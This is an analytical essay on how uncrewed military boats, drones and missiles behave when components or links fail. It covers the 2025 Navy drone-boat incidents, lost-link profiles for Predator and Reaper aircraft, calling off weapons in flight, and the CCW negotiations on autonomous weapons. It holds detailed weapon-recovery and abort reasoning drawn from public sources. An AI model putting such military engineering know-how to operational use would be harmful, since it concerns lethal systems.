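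These were written programs, and learned models may fail together more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on the same legal questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. A designer who picks the three best models may therefore be picking three that fail together. Neither study tested target images, so neither can tell a weapon designer what percentage of objects every detector would get wrong. Nagao and Machida, who worked with images in a driving simulator, show that this percentage matters because no voting rule can recover those objects.

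Different models can also fail together because they all receive the same bad evidence, as *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues. If three models rely on one fogged camera, all three get fogged images. Adding a second kind of sensor, such as radar, protects against this better than adding a fourth model. Unlike a lift, a weapon also faces an enemy looking for whatever fools all of its channels, so a shared portion of failures that was 5% in testing may be much higher in battle.

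### Where stopping is cheap and where it isn't

Before launch, in storage and in maintenance, a weapon is protecting nobody, and the people most at risk from it are those working beside it. Shutting down only causes a delay, so it is nearly always the better response to a fault. Duplicate parts are useful here too, but as separate locks. A Department of Defense guide recommends at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent a launch by itself. If each fails to prevent a launch once in 1,000 times, independently of the other, both fail together once in a million. However, either feature can also jam and block a launch that somebody wants, which doesn't matter in a storage bunker but might matter a great deal under attack. This is a good reason for the guide's advice to load and energize weapons as late as possible, since until then a weapon can shut down after almost any fault.

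Self-defense is the clearest case for keeping a weapon working after a fault, as the Stark and Patriot cases show. Moving in formation or traffic is a less obvious one, because stopping is itself a maneuver that the others may not expect. If a driverless truck in the middle of a convoy brakes hard because a sensor has failed, the truck behind may run into it, and if the convoy is under fire, everyone behind is stuck there. The truck should keep its steering and speed long enough to warn the others, pull out and then stop.

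A vehicle can shut down one function after a fault and keep others running. A drone boat whose target recognition has failed can lock its gun and keep steering, at least when nobody depends on the gun for protection. This works only if the fault doesn't spread to the steering. The guide therefore calls for physical and functional separation of safety-related software, and gives the example of a ground vehicle that runs its stability checks on a different processor from its navigation.

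### The drone boats of 2025

Three US tests between May and July 2025 show how these choices can go wrong at sea. Several of the boats tested were Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), 16-foot uncrewed boats built by BlackSea Technologies. The Pentagon was buying thousands of air and sea drones under its Replicator program and wanted them to work together using software from several companies.

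In May the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Lattice, the defense company Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a potential hazard to other vessels, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Military personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. In a routine follow-up report, four sailors accused company representatives of misguiding the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and vetted. The Navy said that the exercise was handled safely.

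The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats were idled. Even if each of the 30 boats had an independent one in ten chance of stalling, more than a dozen would stall together in only about two of every million fleet launches, so coincidence is a very unlikely explanation. The boats ran the same software, and a fleet of 30 boats with one program has little more protection against a software fault than a single boat.

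Anduril replied in a blog post that "we do fail … a lot" and that this was part of developing quickly. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company argued that large integration events are the right place to find problems because they bring together systems built on different assumptions. It cited a case, apparently this one, in which several boats needed a tow because of a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, blamed the bad press on established contractors who "fight dirty" (Albergotti 2025, *Anduril CEO*).

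Anduril is right that a test without failures teaches little, but the sailors complained that the company had misled them and that people could die. A fast repair afterwards addresses neither complaint.

The phrase "automatically idled" suggests that the idling was a designed response, in which software that can't use its inputs puts the engine in neutral. If so, the malfunction was the rejection that came before it. The Department of Defense wants an uncrewed system to reject commands that aren't valid for its current state and to notify the operator at once. The public accounts don't establish whether the commands in May were valid, or what the operators saw on their screens. Neutral is a reasonable default for one boat in open water, but a much worse one when the whole group goes into neutral at the same time, at night, with other vessels around.

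The second accident happened on 23 June in Channel Islands Harbor in California, and this time a boat failed to stay shut down. Support vessels were towing drone boats out to sea with their engines in neutral and their autonomy off. According to an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an operator on the dock mistakenly sent one boat a message that unlocked its autonomous mode. The boat ran software from the contractor L3Harris and had a rule to stay 80 meters from every other object, but it was tied to a towboat.

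The drone boat sped off to get clear, dragging the line, and then swerved from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The drone boat then turned back towards him, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain put his vessel between them, and a third boat pulled the man out. He escaped without serious injury, three minutes after the drone boat first moved.

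The 80-meter rule is sensible in open water, but the boat could not obey it under tow, presumably on a much shorter line, and its attempts to do so made it increasingly dangerous. A single mistaken message had removed the lock, although the Pentagon's guide recommends requiring at least two independent messages, in the proper order, for safety-significant commands. The captain also had no way to take control. The Navy's preliminary finding, reported in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, was that an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on. L3Harris said that the operator wasn't its employee. The program then added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. A hidden mode had also contributed to the Patriot shootdown of April 2003.

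In July, in another test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters. The two boats came from rival builders, BlackSea and Saronic. A person with direct knowledge of the June and July accidents blamed both on software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the outside autonomy software. The Pentagon later paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million.

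The word "unexpectedly" suggests that the July stall was a malfunction, and no published account describes it as a deliberate fallback. The danger to the boat behind was the same either way, because a stopped boat is safe only if everything around it can see it and steer clear, and that day the boat behind couldn't. But engineers can fix a malfunction without changing the design, whereas if the boat was designed to stop, they need a different default, such as moving out of the traffic first or broadcasting a warning.

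The Pentagon's example of a bad stop, the boat that circled until its fuel ran out, is more clear-cut, because the boat was certainly designed to respond that way. The engine kept driving the boat after its steering cable snapped. In empty water, idling, as the boats did in May, would have been better. A second steering cable would have been better still, provided that whatever snapped the first did not also break the second.

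The Navy has since given such boats harder jobs. In June 2026 a drone boat made by Saronic rescued the crew of a helicopter that had gone down at sea (Novelly, 2026, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*). It couldn't have done that under a fixed rule to stay 80 meters from everything. In July the Navy confirmed the GARC's first live-fire training exercise (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). A year earlier, according to Manson, Replicator's managers were not comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. If a boat carrying ammunition idles as the boats did in May, the crew sent to tow it will have to approach a weapon without knowing what state it is in.

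## Where should an uncrewed aircraft go when it loses its link?

An uncrewed airplane that loses contact with its operator has to keep flying, whereas a boat can drift with its engine in neutral. This loss of the radio or satellite connection, called lost link, happens often enough that uncrewed aircraft carry stored instructions for it, known as a lost-link profile. The most common instruction is to fly home, according to StrategyPage's *AWOL UAV Syndrome* (2017), which also describes an Army Shadow drone that didn't return. A hiker found the Shadow, which can stay up for about nine hours, in remote mountains about a thousand kilometers away. It hadn't burned, so it had apparently flown until its fuel ran out.

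Returning home is a good default for an unarmed drone over its own country, but a riskier one for an armed drone coming back from a battlefield. Several aircraft have also failed to start the return flight after losing their link.

### How a lost-link profile works

The link consists of an uplink, which carries the pilot's commands to the aircraft, and a downlink, which returns video and instrument readings. If only the downlink fails, the pilot can't see anything, but the aircraft still receives commands, so its software doesn't start the lost-link profile. The Predator is an armed propeller drone that crews in the United States usually fly by satellite. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of a Predator that disappeared in July 2011 says the Air Force's checklist tells crews to turn off the command link too in this case, presumably so that the profile starts.

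The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a 2023 crash at Kanoya, Japan, describes what the larger MQ-9 Reaper does when its uplink stops. The flight computer first waits for a set period, the arming time, in case the signal returns. If it doesn't return and the aircraft is below a preset altitude, the aircraft climbs on a preset heading, usually in line with the runway. Once it reaches that altitude, it begins its "emergency mission", a stored route. If the uplink returns at any point, the computer cancels the procedure and the pilot is back in direct control, unless the aircraft was already flying itself when the link dropped.

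The arming time is a compromise. A Predator cruises at 84 miles an hour, so each minute of waiting takes it another 1.4 miles along its existing course. But if the wait is too short, every brief dropout triggers an unwanted maneuver. The Department of Defense also wants uncrewed systems to distinguish an unexpected loss of contact from a planned one, since a crew may stop transmitting on purpose.

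An aircraft near the ground has little time to wait for its link to return. If a Reaper loses its uplink during takeoff or landing, its software can apply full power and climb away from people and buildings. During takeoff, a Reaper with no uplink continues without the pilot once it has passed 50 knots, according to AFSOC, the Air Force's special operations command. In one accident, a leftward drift was then not corrected, and the Reaper ran off the runway, hit a sign and burned.

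The stored route ends at a recovery point, where a crew at the airfield can try to make direct radio contact with the aircraft and land it. Some aircraft can also land by themselves. The others circle until somebody regains the link or the fuel runs out.

### Who loads the route, and how it goes out of date

On a Predator, the mission's pilot enters the route the aircraft will fly if it loses its link, according to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on an aircraft that vanished in September 2017. The most detailed public account of how people choose such routes comes from the investigation of a civilian crash. In April 2006 a Predator B, a close relative of the Reaper, crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, while patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates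 US transport accidents, reported its findings in its *Safety Recommendation* (2007).

A contractor had written several lost-link routes, and Customs had accepted them as proposed. The aircraft would fly each route as a loop until it regained the link or ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route. The investigators found that there was no standard, safety-based method for choosing the routes, that too little effort had gone into keeping them away from towns and valuable property, and that pilots didn't know what path the aircraft would first take after losing its link.

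One pilot entered a lost-link altitude at takeoff and did not raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that needed a higher one. If the link had failed, the aircraft could have descended out of its protected airspace. The link would also have been harder to regain, because radio reaches a high aircraft more easily. Customs had also changed some routes without telling air traffic control.

A war produces more changes of this kind. The front line may move across the recovery point, or commanders may close the corridor that the route follows. The aircraft can change too. If a missile fails to leave its rack, a crowded base becomes a bad place to land. An operator can correct the route only while the link works, so someone has to check it throughout the mission. The person flying a drone when its link fails may not be the person who chose its route. The Predator that disappeared in July 2011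 was on its fifth crew in nineteen hours, though nothing suggests that its route was out of date.

In its guide, the Department of Defense recommends basing alternative recovery points on the fuel remaining, because a target may be too far away for a drone to get home. It also warns against programming no return points, which would leave the drone flying out of range.

### Plans that never started

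On 13 September 2009 a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan stopped responding to its controllers and kept flying towards the border. It was armed and heading for Tajikistan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, which relays a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents. Public accounts don't describe its stored plan, but The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reported that it hadn't followed its safety protocols. After repeated attempts to regain control failed, an F-15E fired a missile that knocked out the Reaper's engine. At the last minute the controller regained the link and steered the drone into a remote mountainside.

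In Air & Space Magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, an Air Force spokesman says the order to engage the Reaper came only "after exhausting all options" for regaining control. The US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* reports no civilian injuries or damage and gives no cause for the loss of control. The outcome depended on a crewed fighter within reach and an empty mountain nearby, neither of which a stored route could guarantee.

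The Navy had a simpler plan for the MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter. If it lost contact, it was supposed to return to the airfield at once and land, according to a Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. On 2 August 2010, operators in Maryland lost contact about 75 minutes after takeoff, according to FlightGlobal (2010). The helicopter instead flew 23 miles north-northwest, into the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that the helicopter was about 40 miles from the capital and that controllers regained control about 20 minutes after losing contact. They did so by switching to another ground station.

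The Navy blamed a software anomaly. According to The Register, a command had apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and the software abandoned the routine. The maker, Northrop Grumman, had shown in June 2003 that an earlier Fire Scout could return, land and shut itself down after testers deliberately cut its links. SpaceWar's *Fire Scout UAV Performs Lost Comms Autonomous Recovery And Shutdown* (2003) notes that there was no communication during that recovery. A test that cuts the link completely can't show what happens when a stray command gets through, and a failing radio link is likely to cut in and out.

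Several Predators have failed to get home probably because whatever cut the link also disabled the aircraft. The Predator that disappeared in July 2011 was carrying a Hellfire missile and had a plan to fly to a set location and wait there. Air traffic controllers looked for it on radar three minutes after contact ended and found nothing. The manufacturer, General Atomics, concluded that a single catastrophic failure had most likely prevented both communication and control. It listed several parts that could have caused this, including circuit boards in the primary control module and the wires that powered the module. Nobody found the wreckage or the missile.

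Other Predator losses fit the same pattern. The US Air Force attributed one in 2011 to lightning that struck before the aircraft could complete its return. After a loss in September 2012, investigators thought a power failure might have come first, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cause of Predator Crash Remains a Mystery*. In June 2015, the US Air Force found, an engine fire left a Predator without thrust, link or working controls. On 21 August 2017, a Predator that had taken off from Incirlik, Turkey, lost its satellite link and never attempted its emergency mission, according to Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019). General Atomics again suspected the primary control module and blamed rough handling in shipping or storage. Air Force investigators rejected this explanation, partly because the aircraft had flown normally for 90 minutes.

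A lost-link profile is in effect a second channel that takes over from the pilot, and it adds little protection if it depends on the same module as the radio. A better route would not have helped these Predators, but a backup for that module might have.

The other losses remain unexplained. When a Predator lost its link on 4 September 2017, radar controllers and a fighter searched around its last position and along its emergency route but couldn't confirm they had found it. A Predator carrying a Hellfire crashed after losing contact on 20 April 2009, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). Another disappeared on 13 May that year, and the US Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) gives no cause. These reports don't establish how often lost-link profiles work, because the Air Force doesn't convene an accident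 board for a drone that returns to base. The Register calls lost communications a routine event that seldom has serious consequences.

### The risks of the trip home

An aircraft that heads home after losing its link may have to pass its own side's air defenses. The British Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003 was returning to base, and its two crew members could have answered a radio call. A drone with no link can't reply to a challenge, and its transponder may not answer either. After the Predator B's engine stopped near Nogales, the aircraft turned off its transponder to save battery power, and air traffic control could no longer identify it or read its altitude. The Fire Scout that lost its link in 2010, however, transmitted a code signaling to controllers that it had lost communications.

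Air defenders can also recognize a returning drone by its route, as long as they have the current one and the drone follows it. If the route has changed since their last briefing, a drone that is on course will look out of place. The NTSB asked for the transponder to keep working after an engine failure, and for regular meetings between pilots and air traffic controllers. Military drones need similar arrangements with missile batteries, but the enemy may be listening to their transponder signals.

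A drone that loses its link may return armed. In its guide for designers, the Department of Defense asks them to plan for the return of weapons that are "unexpended and possibly armed", and to let people at the recovery site see that they have made a weapon safe. The guide gives the example of a drone that fails to release a weapon and lands with the munition in an uncertain condition. It also calls for a way to stop parts from moving during recovery. The US Air Force's 2023 operations manual for the Reaper, *AFMAN11-2MQ-9V3*, has separate sections on unexpended ordnance and de-arming. A crew with a working link can follow such procedures before landing. Without a link, the weapons have to lock automatically, and the ground crew should still treat them as unlocked when approaching the aircraft.

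A drone flying straight home can also show the enemy where it came from. This matters much more for a small team launching drones from a field near the front than for a large air base whose position the enemy already knows. A recovery point some distance away protects the team, but somebody then has to go out and collect the drone.

Finally, the drone needs an accurate estimate of its position. The Department of Defense lists both denied satellite navigation and a lost communications link among the hazards a design should cover, and an enemy who jams one may jam the other. A drone can fall back on instruments that estimate its position from its own movements, but their errors grow over time. If the estimate drifts by two kilometers an hour, the drone will be eight kilometers off after four hours, which could put it outside its safe corridor or across a border. The Predator of July 2011 had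 switched from its main navigation unit to a GPS receiver before it lost contact, so jamming would have affected it more than an aircraft with both units working.

### When contact returns

A Department of Defense guide describes a drone with instructions to return to base if it loses its link. The link drops just after an operator has commanded the drone to fire, with its mission loaded and its weapons energized. The guide says that if contact returns, the drone and its weapons should default to "the planned or expected state". That could mean the flight home with the weapons locked or the strike that the operator ordered.

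The guide's other recommendations make the locked state the better choice. It suggests a time of validity for safety-significant commands and an expiration time for any permission to attack a target. Without these, the drone could carry out an old order in a new situation. A truck driving at 50 kilometers an hour travels about eight kilometers in ten minutes, and something else may be standing where it was. An order may also be in transit when the link fails and reach the drone only when it is already flying home, so the guide suggests limiting how long undelivered messages remain valid.

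A sensible rule would let the drone carry out an order it has received until the permission expires, then lock its weapons and follow the stored route. When contact returns, the drone should stay on that route and report its position, its weapons' status and whether it fired. The operator may have no other way of knowing about the shot. If troops still need the strike, the operator can order it again in seconds. (A weapon that loses its link in the last seconds of an attack has no time for any of this.)

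It also matters who controls the engine, as the crash of a Reaper at Kanoya in August 2023 showed. The aircraft had just touched down, and the pilot had moved the throttle to idle as usual. Three seconds later the uplink failed. The software applied full power, as designed, and the aircraft took off again. Six seconds after that, the uplink returned, ending a 15-second outage, and control reverted to the pilot's settings, with the throttle still at idle. The Reaper stalled four seconds later. The pilot eventually pushed the throttle forward but raised the nose too steeply, and the $21.5 million aircraft hit the runway.

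The US Air Force listed the loss of uplink and the crew's response as the causes. Standard practice was to match the throttle to what the software was doing, or to turn off the ground antenna so that the link couldn't return. The crew had received clear warnings and did neither. But it is odd for safety to depend on keeping the link from returning, and a similar accident had happened in March 2016. A Predator crew switched consoles after a lockup, with the new console's throttle at idle, and believed that the aircraft was flying its emergency mission. According to the US Air Force, the aircraft had regained its command link and was following the idle setting.

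The Nogales crash also began with a change of console. A lever on the second console that normally adjusts the camera cuts off the fuel when that console is flying the aircraft, and it was in the position that stops the engine. The NTSB reported a resulting proposal to block switching between consoles whenever their levers disagree. If the same check had applied when the link returned, the Reaper at Kanoya would have kept climbing under its own software until the pilot's throttle matched. Like the safeguard that the Patriot batteries lacked in 2003, this check would require a person to take control deliberately.

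### Hold, land somewhere else, or ditch

Flying home has three main alternatives, and each suits a different situation.

| Fallback | Suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold in a circle | Short dropouts in clear airspace | Jamming persists while fuel runs down, or the enemy attacks the drone |
| Fly home | A short route that air defenders know | Friendly fire, or a live weapon among ground crew |
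| Land at a chosen point | Long missions, with friendly forces at the point | Capture, if the front has moved |
| Ditch or crash on purpose | A drone that can't land safely, with nobody below | Wreckage and munitions left behind |

Holding is usually worth trying first, because most links return. How long a drone can hold depends on its fuel and the flight home. Suppose a Predator loses its link 420 miles from home with seven hours of fuel, and the crew wants to keep one hour in reserve. At 84 miles an hour the flight takes five hours, so the aircraft can circle for an hour first. With a 20-mile-an-hour headwind the flight takes more than six and a half hours, so the aircraft should leave at once. If its lost-link profile had a fixed hour of holding, it would run out of fuel 36 miles short of the runway. A profile should therefore calculate the holding time from the fuel and wind, which an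 aircraft can measure without a link.

The drone also needs an instruction for when it can't get home. Soon after the Nogales crash, Warwick reported that the Predator B was meant to fly to a safe loiter area closer to base, with a 30-minute limit, and to come down at a programmed place if the link wasn't restored. The NTSB later found that the procedure only provided for the aircraft to crash somewhere along the route, and recommended a safe zone. If the engine has stopped, as it had at Nogales, the zone has to be within gliding distance.

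Sometimes ditching is the best option even with a working link. A Fire Scout returning to the frigate USS Simpson couldn't lock on to the system that guides it to the deck. After several approaches, the operators moved it a safe distance from the ship and ditched it in the sea, according to NAVAIR's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps*. Bringing an aircraft down on enemy-held land could give the enemy its secrets, a risk illustrated by the US stealth drone that came down in Iran in 2011.

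The newest uncrewed combat aircraft face the same choices, but their developers have published little about what they chose. The YFQ-42A, a jet that General Atomics is building to fly alongside the US Air Force's crewed fighters, crashed in California in April 2026. Investigators traced the crash to an autopilot error about the aircraft's weight and center of gravity, and flights resumed in May after a software fix, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. That explanation doesn't cover where a YFQ-42A goes when it loses its link, but an aircraft on a lost-link route depends on its autopilot, so the same error could have made any of the four fallbacks fail.

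There is good reason not to publish the recovery points. An enemy who knew them could wait there, and US Customs treated the details of its own routes as security-sensitive even in peacetime. But missile battery crews along a route need those details, including any changes made that morning.

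## Can a weapon already in flight be called off safely?

An aircraft that has lost its link follows a route stored in advance. While the link works, a person can still intervene, even after a missile has been launched. If an operator watching a missile's camera feed sees a bus pull up beside the target, the law of armed conflict may require the operator to stop the attack. But a missile can't stop in the air, so an order to abort mainly changes where it comes down.

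### Who has to stop the attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also check these things beforehand, so the duty to cancel mostly concerns what they learn later. The duty protects civilians, not the attacker's own troops, who depend on orders and procedures instead.

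The duty to verify a target falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The clause on cancelling doesn't specify who must act, and lawyers usually read it as also covering the people who carry out the attack, since a pilot or gunner is often the first to see that something is wrong. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend. On that reading, an officer steering a bomb by its camera has the duty while steering can still change the outcome, but a crew that fires a missile with no data link no longer has it after launch.

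The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives a version of the rule for states that haven't joined the Protocol, such as the United States. It requires each side to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack, although the word "feasible" isn't in Article 57(2)(b). Several states define feasible as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A side therefore doesn't break the rule by failing to recall a weapon that can't be recalled.

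This gives attackers an incentive to use weapons that report little and can receive few orders, because the users of such weapons have fewer obligations after launch. Another clause of Article 57 partly addresses this by obliging attackers to take feasible precautions when they choose their weapons. Near a busy street, a commander may have to use a missile that an operator can divert if one is in stock. But the commander has no such choice if the defense ministry bought only missiles that can't be diverted.

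### Fifteen seconds left

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, an American F-15E attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia with two bombs that a crew member steered by video. A passenger train came onto the bridge just before the first bomb hit. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said the crew member saw it less than a second before impact. The second bomb, aimed at the other end of the bridge, hit the train too. At least ten people died. A committee of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered another analysis that allowed more time, but still put the time available at less than seven or eight seconds. The committee advised against an investigation, although its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless with the second bomb.

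A simple example shows how little an operator can do in that time. A missile flying at 250 meters per second with 20 seconds to run is 5,000 meters from its target. If the operator needs 5 seconds to notice the bus, judge the situation and give the order, 15 seconds and 3,750 meters remain. Assume that the missile can accelerate sideways at 10 meters per second squared, about the pull of gravity. In t seconds it can move sideways by roughly

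½ × 10 × t²

which comes to 1,125 meters in 15 seconds. If it can also dive early, the ground within reach is a wedge that starts below the missile and widens towards the target. Its area is about 250 × 10 × t³ / 3.

| Time the operator takes | Time left | Distance to target | Sideways reach | Ground within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 s | 5,000 m | 2,000 m | 6.7 km² |
| 5 s | 15 s | 3,750 m | 1,125 m | 2.8 km² |
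| 10 s | 10 s | 2,500 m | 500 m | 0.8 km² |
| 15 s | 5 s | 1,250 m | 125 m | 0.1 km² |
| 18 s | 2 s | 500 m | 20 m | under 0.01 km² |

The area shrinks with the cube of the time left, so an operator who takes 5 seconds to decide loses more than half of it. If a satellite relay delays the order by another 2 seconds, the operator also loses about a third of the remaining 2.8 square kilometers.

An order to abort can also come too late to help the people at the target. If the warhead can kill at 200 meters, the missile has to steer at least that far away from them, which takes a little over 6 seconds. An operator who needs 5 seconds to respond must therefore see a bus at the target at least 11 seconds before impact, when the missile is still 2.8 kilometers away.

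How far a weapon can be steered sideways depends on the time left and not on its speed, so the table roughly applies to Grdelica too. The crew member had seven or eight seconds of warning. If deciding took five, the two or three seconds left were enough to move the first bomb perhaps 20 to 45 meters. A bomb of about 900 kilograms landing that close to a train would probably still have killed passengers. The second bomb is harder to excuse, because by then the crew had seen the train.

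Speed does matter if the weapon has to turn back. At 250 meters per second and the same sideways acceleration, a half-circle turn has a radius of 6,250 meters and takes 79 seconds. For a propeller-driven munition at 40 meters per second, the radius is 160 meters and the turn takes 13 seconds. That is why a small drone can break off an attack and go round again, but a cruise missile on its final approach can't.

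### Where it comes down instead

A crew can divert a laser-guided missile by moving the laser spot it follows from the target to an empty place. The warhead normally still explodes there at full strength, so anyone nearby is in as much danger as people at the target would have been. Israel has published video of its crews steering missiles into open ground after people walked into view. The videos show that diversion can work, but not how often, because an air force chooses which videos to publish.

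Crews save time by picking the spot to divert the weapon to before they fire, but they have to decide how far from the target it should be. In the example above, the weapon can reach a spot 500 meters to the side of the target until 10 seconds before impact, but a spot 1,000 meters away only until 14 seconds before. The farther spot better protects the people around the target, but the weapon can't reach it if the order comes late.

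Some missiles can abort an attack without an order. Storm Shadow, an Anglo-French cruise missile with a 450-kilogram warhead, compares what its camera sees near the end of the flight with a stored image of the target. If the two don't match and the risk to civilians is high, it can fly to a crash point that planners chose before launch. This helps if the missile has lost its way or smoke hides the target, but not if a bus is parked outside, because the building still matches the stored image. The crash point can also go out of date, like a drone's stored route home. A flight of 250 kilometers at 250 meters per second takes about 17 minutes, long enough for people to enter a quarry that planners thought was empty. A lake or the sea is a better choice where the route allows one.

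A weapon that can circle gives people more time, and comes closest to what the Protocol calls suspending an attack. Israel's Harop, a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and then dives onto a target), can break off its dive and resume circling. The much smaller American Switchblade can do the same, and newer Tomahawk cruise missiles can loiter and receive a new target by satellite. The weapon hurts nobody while it stays up, but the current small Switchblade flies for only about 20 minutes and isn't built to land, so an operator who calls off the attack still has to find somewhere for it to crash. Until then, it carries its explosive over whoever lives below, and the enemy may shoot it down there.

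The usual way to stop an interceptor is to destroy it in the air, which is what the Army board in 2003 thought a Patriot officer should have done after the launch. The pieces keep moving forward as they fall. If a missile flying at 250 meters per second breaks up at a height of 500 meters, they fall for about 10 seconds. Without air resistance they would travel another 2,500 meters, so if the missile was 10 seconds from its target, they would still reach it. Air resistance brings most of them down earlier, on people under the flight path who were in no danger before. This is still far better than a complete warhead landing in a crowd, and over the sea it may hurt nobody. It's a poor choice for a cruise missile flying just above the rooftops, because an explosion 50 meters above a street is nearly as dangerous as one in it.

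Recovery is the only option that drops nothing on bystanders. The Harop can fly back and land if it finds no target, and so can Roadrunner, Anduril's jet-powered interceptor. But the weapon then brings its explosive back to its crew. It also needs a way to land and enough fuel for the return trip, so it can go at most half as far as it could on a one-way flight. Most missiles have neither the fuel to return nor a way to land.

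### What states proposed in Geneva

Diplomats have been arguing about the same problem for lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of possible rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement in the group, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). By the end of the March 2026 session, more than 70 states supported opening negotiations based on the draft, according to the peace organization WILPF.

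The December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provides that states should ensure that people can deactivate lethal autonomous weapons "in a timely manner" and/or that the weapons have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralize themselves. Because of the "and/or", a missile that nobody can recall would qualify if it had a self-destruct timer. The wording also suits mines, which lie harmlessly in place once deactivated, better than missiles, which still come down. Even with a dead warhead, a 1,300-kilogram missile moving at 250 meters per second has as much kinetic energy as about 10 kilograms of TNT releases. The measure doesn't mention diverting the missile, which in many cases would be safest.

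In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September 2026, Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the ability to deactivate or neutralize a weapon in the text. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial, machine-made transcript, records the positions taken that week. The United Arab Emirates supported the measure as a safeguard for when a weapon departs from its task or from the law. The ICRC saw it as part of a minimum that states shouldn't dilute, and noted that users must be able to deactivate the weapon but need not do so in every case. Australia and Canada rejected any reading that made such measures compulsory in all circumstances, and Israel wanted to add "where appropriate".

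States disagreed most sharply over an Irish proposal that people must remain able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that in air defense a threat may arrive within seconds, leaving no time for a person to intervene. Finland objected that every weapon has a point of no return after which no person can abort the attack, though an autonomous weapon's own software could still abort at any point.

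Finland is right about the point of no return, which comes about 6 seconds before impact in the example above, but its claim about software goes too far. A computer might save most of the operator's 5 seconds, but with 2 seconds left it can't move the missile more than 20 meters either. The computer would also have to recognize a reason to abort. Software can check whether a building matches a picture, as Storm Shadow's does, but Sri Lanka argued that weighing civilian harm against military advantage takes human reasoning.

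Norway tried to defend the Irish wording by reading it more narrowly. The law requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change, so they must be able to apply the result to the weapon whenever a reassessment is required, but they do not need constant control. Pakistan similarly distinguished care, which is how a commander behaves, from capacity, which is what the commander is able to do. If the rule requires only care, a diligent commander satisfies it even with a weapon that cannot respond to orders after launch. This is the same incentive problem as in Article 57, and the Irish proposal would have dealt with it more directly than existing law does.

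The United States objected to "in a timely manner", arguing that the law sets no abstract time limits on weapons. Drawing on the convention's rules for mines, it proposed instead that states neutralize or deactivate a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer serves the military purpose for which they activated it. It also proposed a separate measure, "to the extent feasible to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene. This is the only wording from that session to include redirecting, and so the closest to what an operator can do with a missile. But it doesn't specify whether states must judge feasibility for the missile they have or for one they could have built with a data link. China's version covered design, since it applied "when developing" the weapons, but it called for deactivation and self-destruction capabilities only "as needed".

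The same word drew objections in the revised draft of 3 September, where the chair had added "as feasible" to the paragraph on the factors people should consider when they exercise judgment. According to a United Nations transcript from that day, Sri Lanka said this would turn a legal duty into an operational preference. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots was also concerned. Most states that spoke were still ready to accept the package.

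The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require constant direct human control. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and called for negotiations on a protocol.

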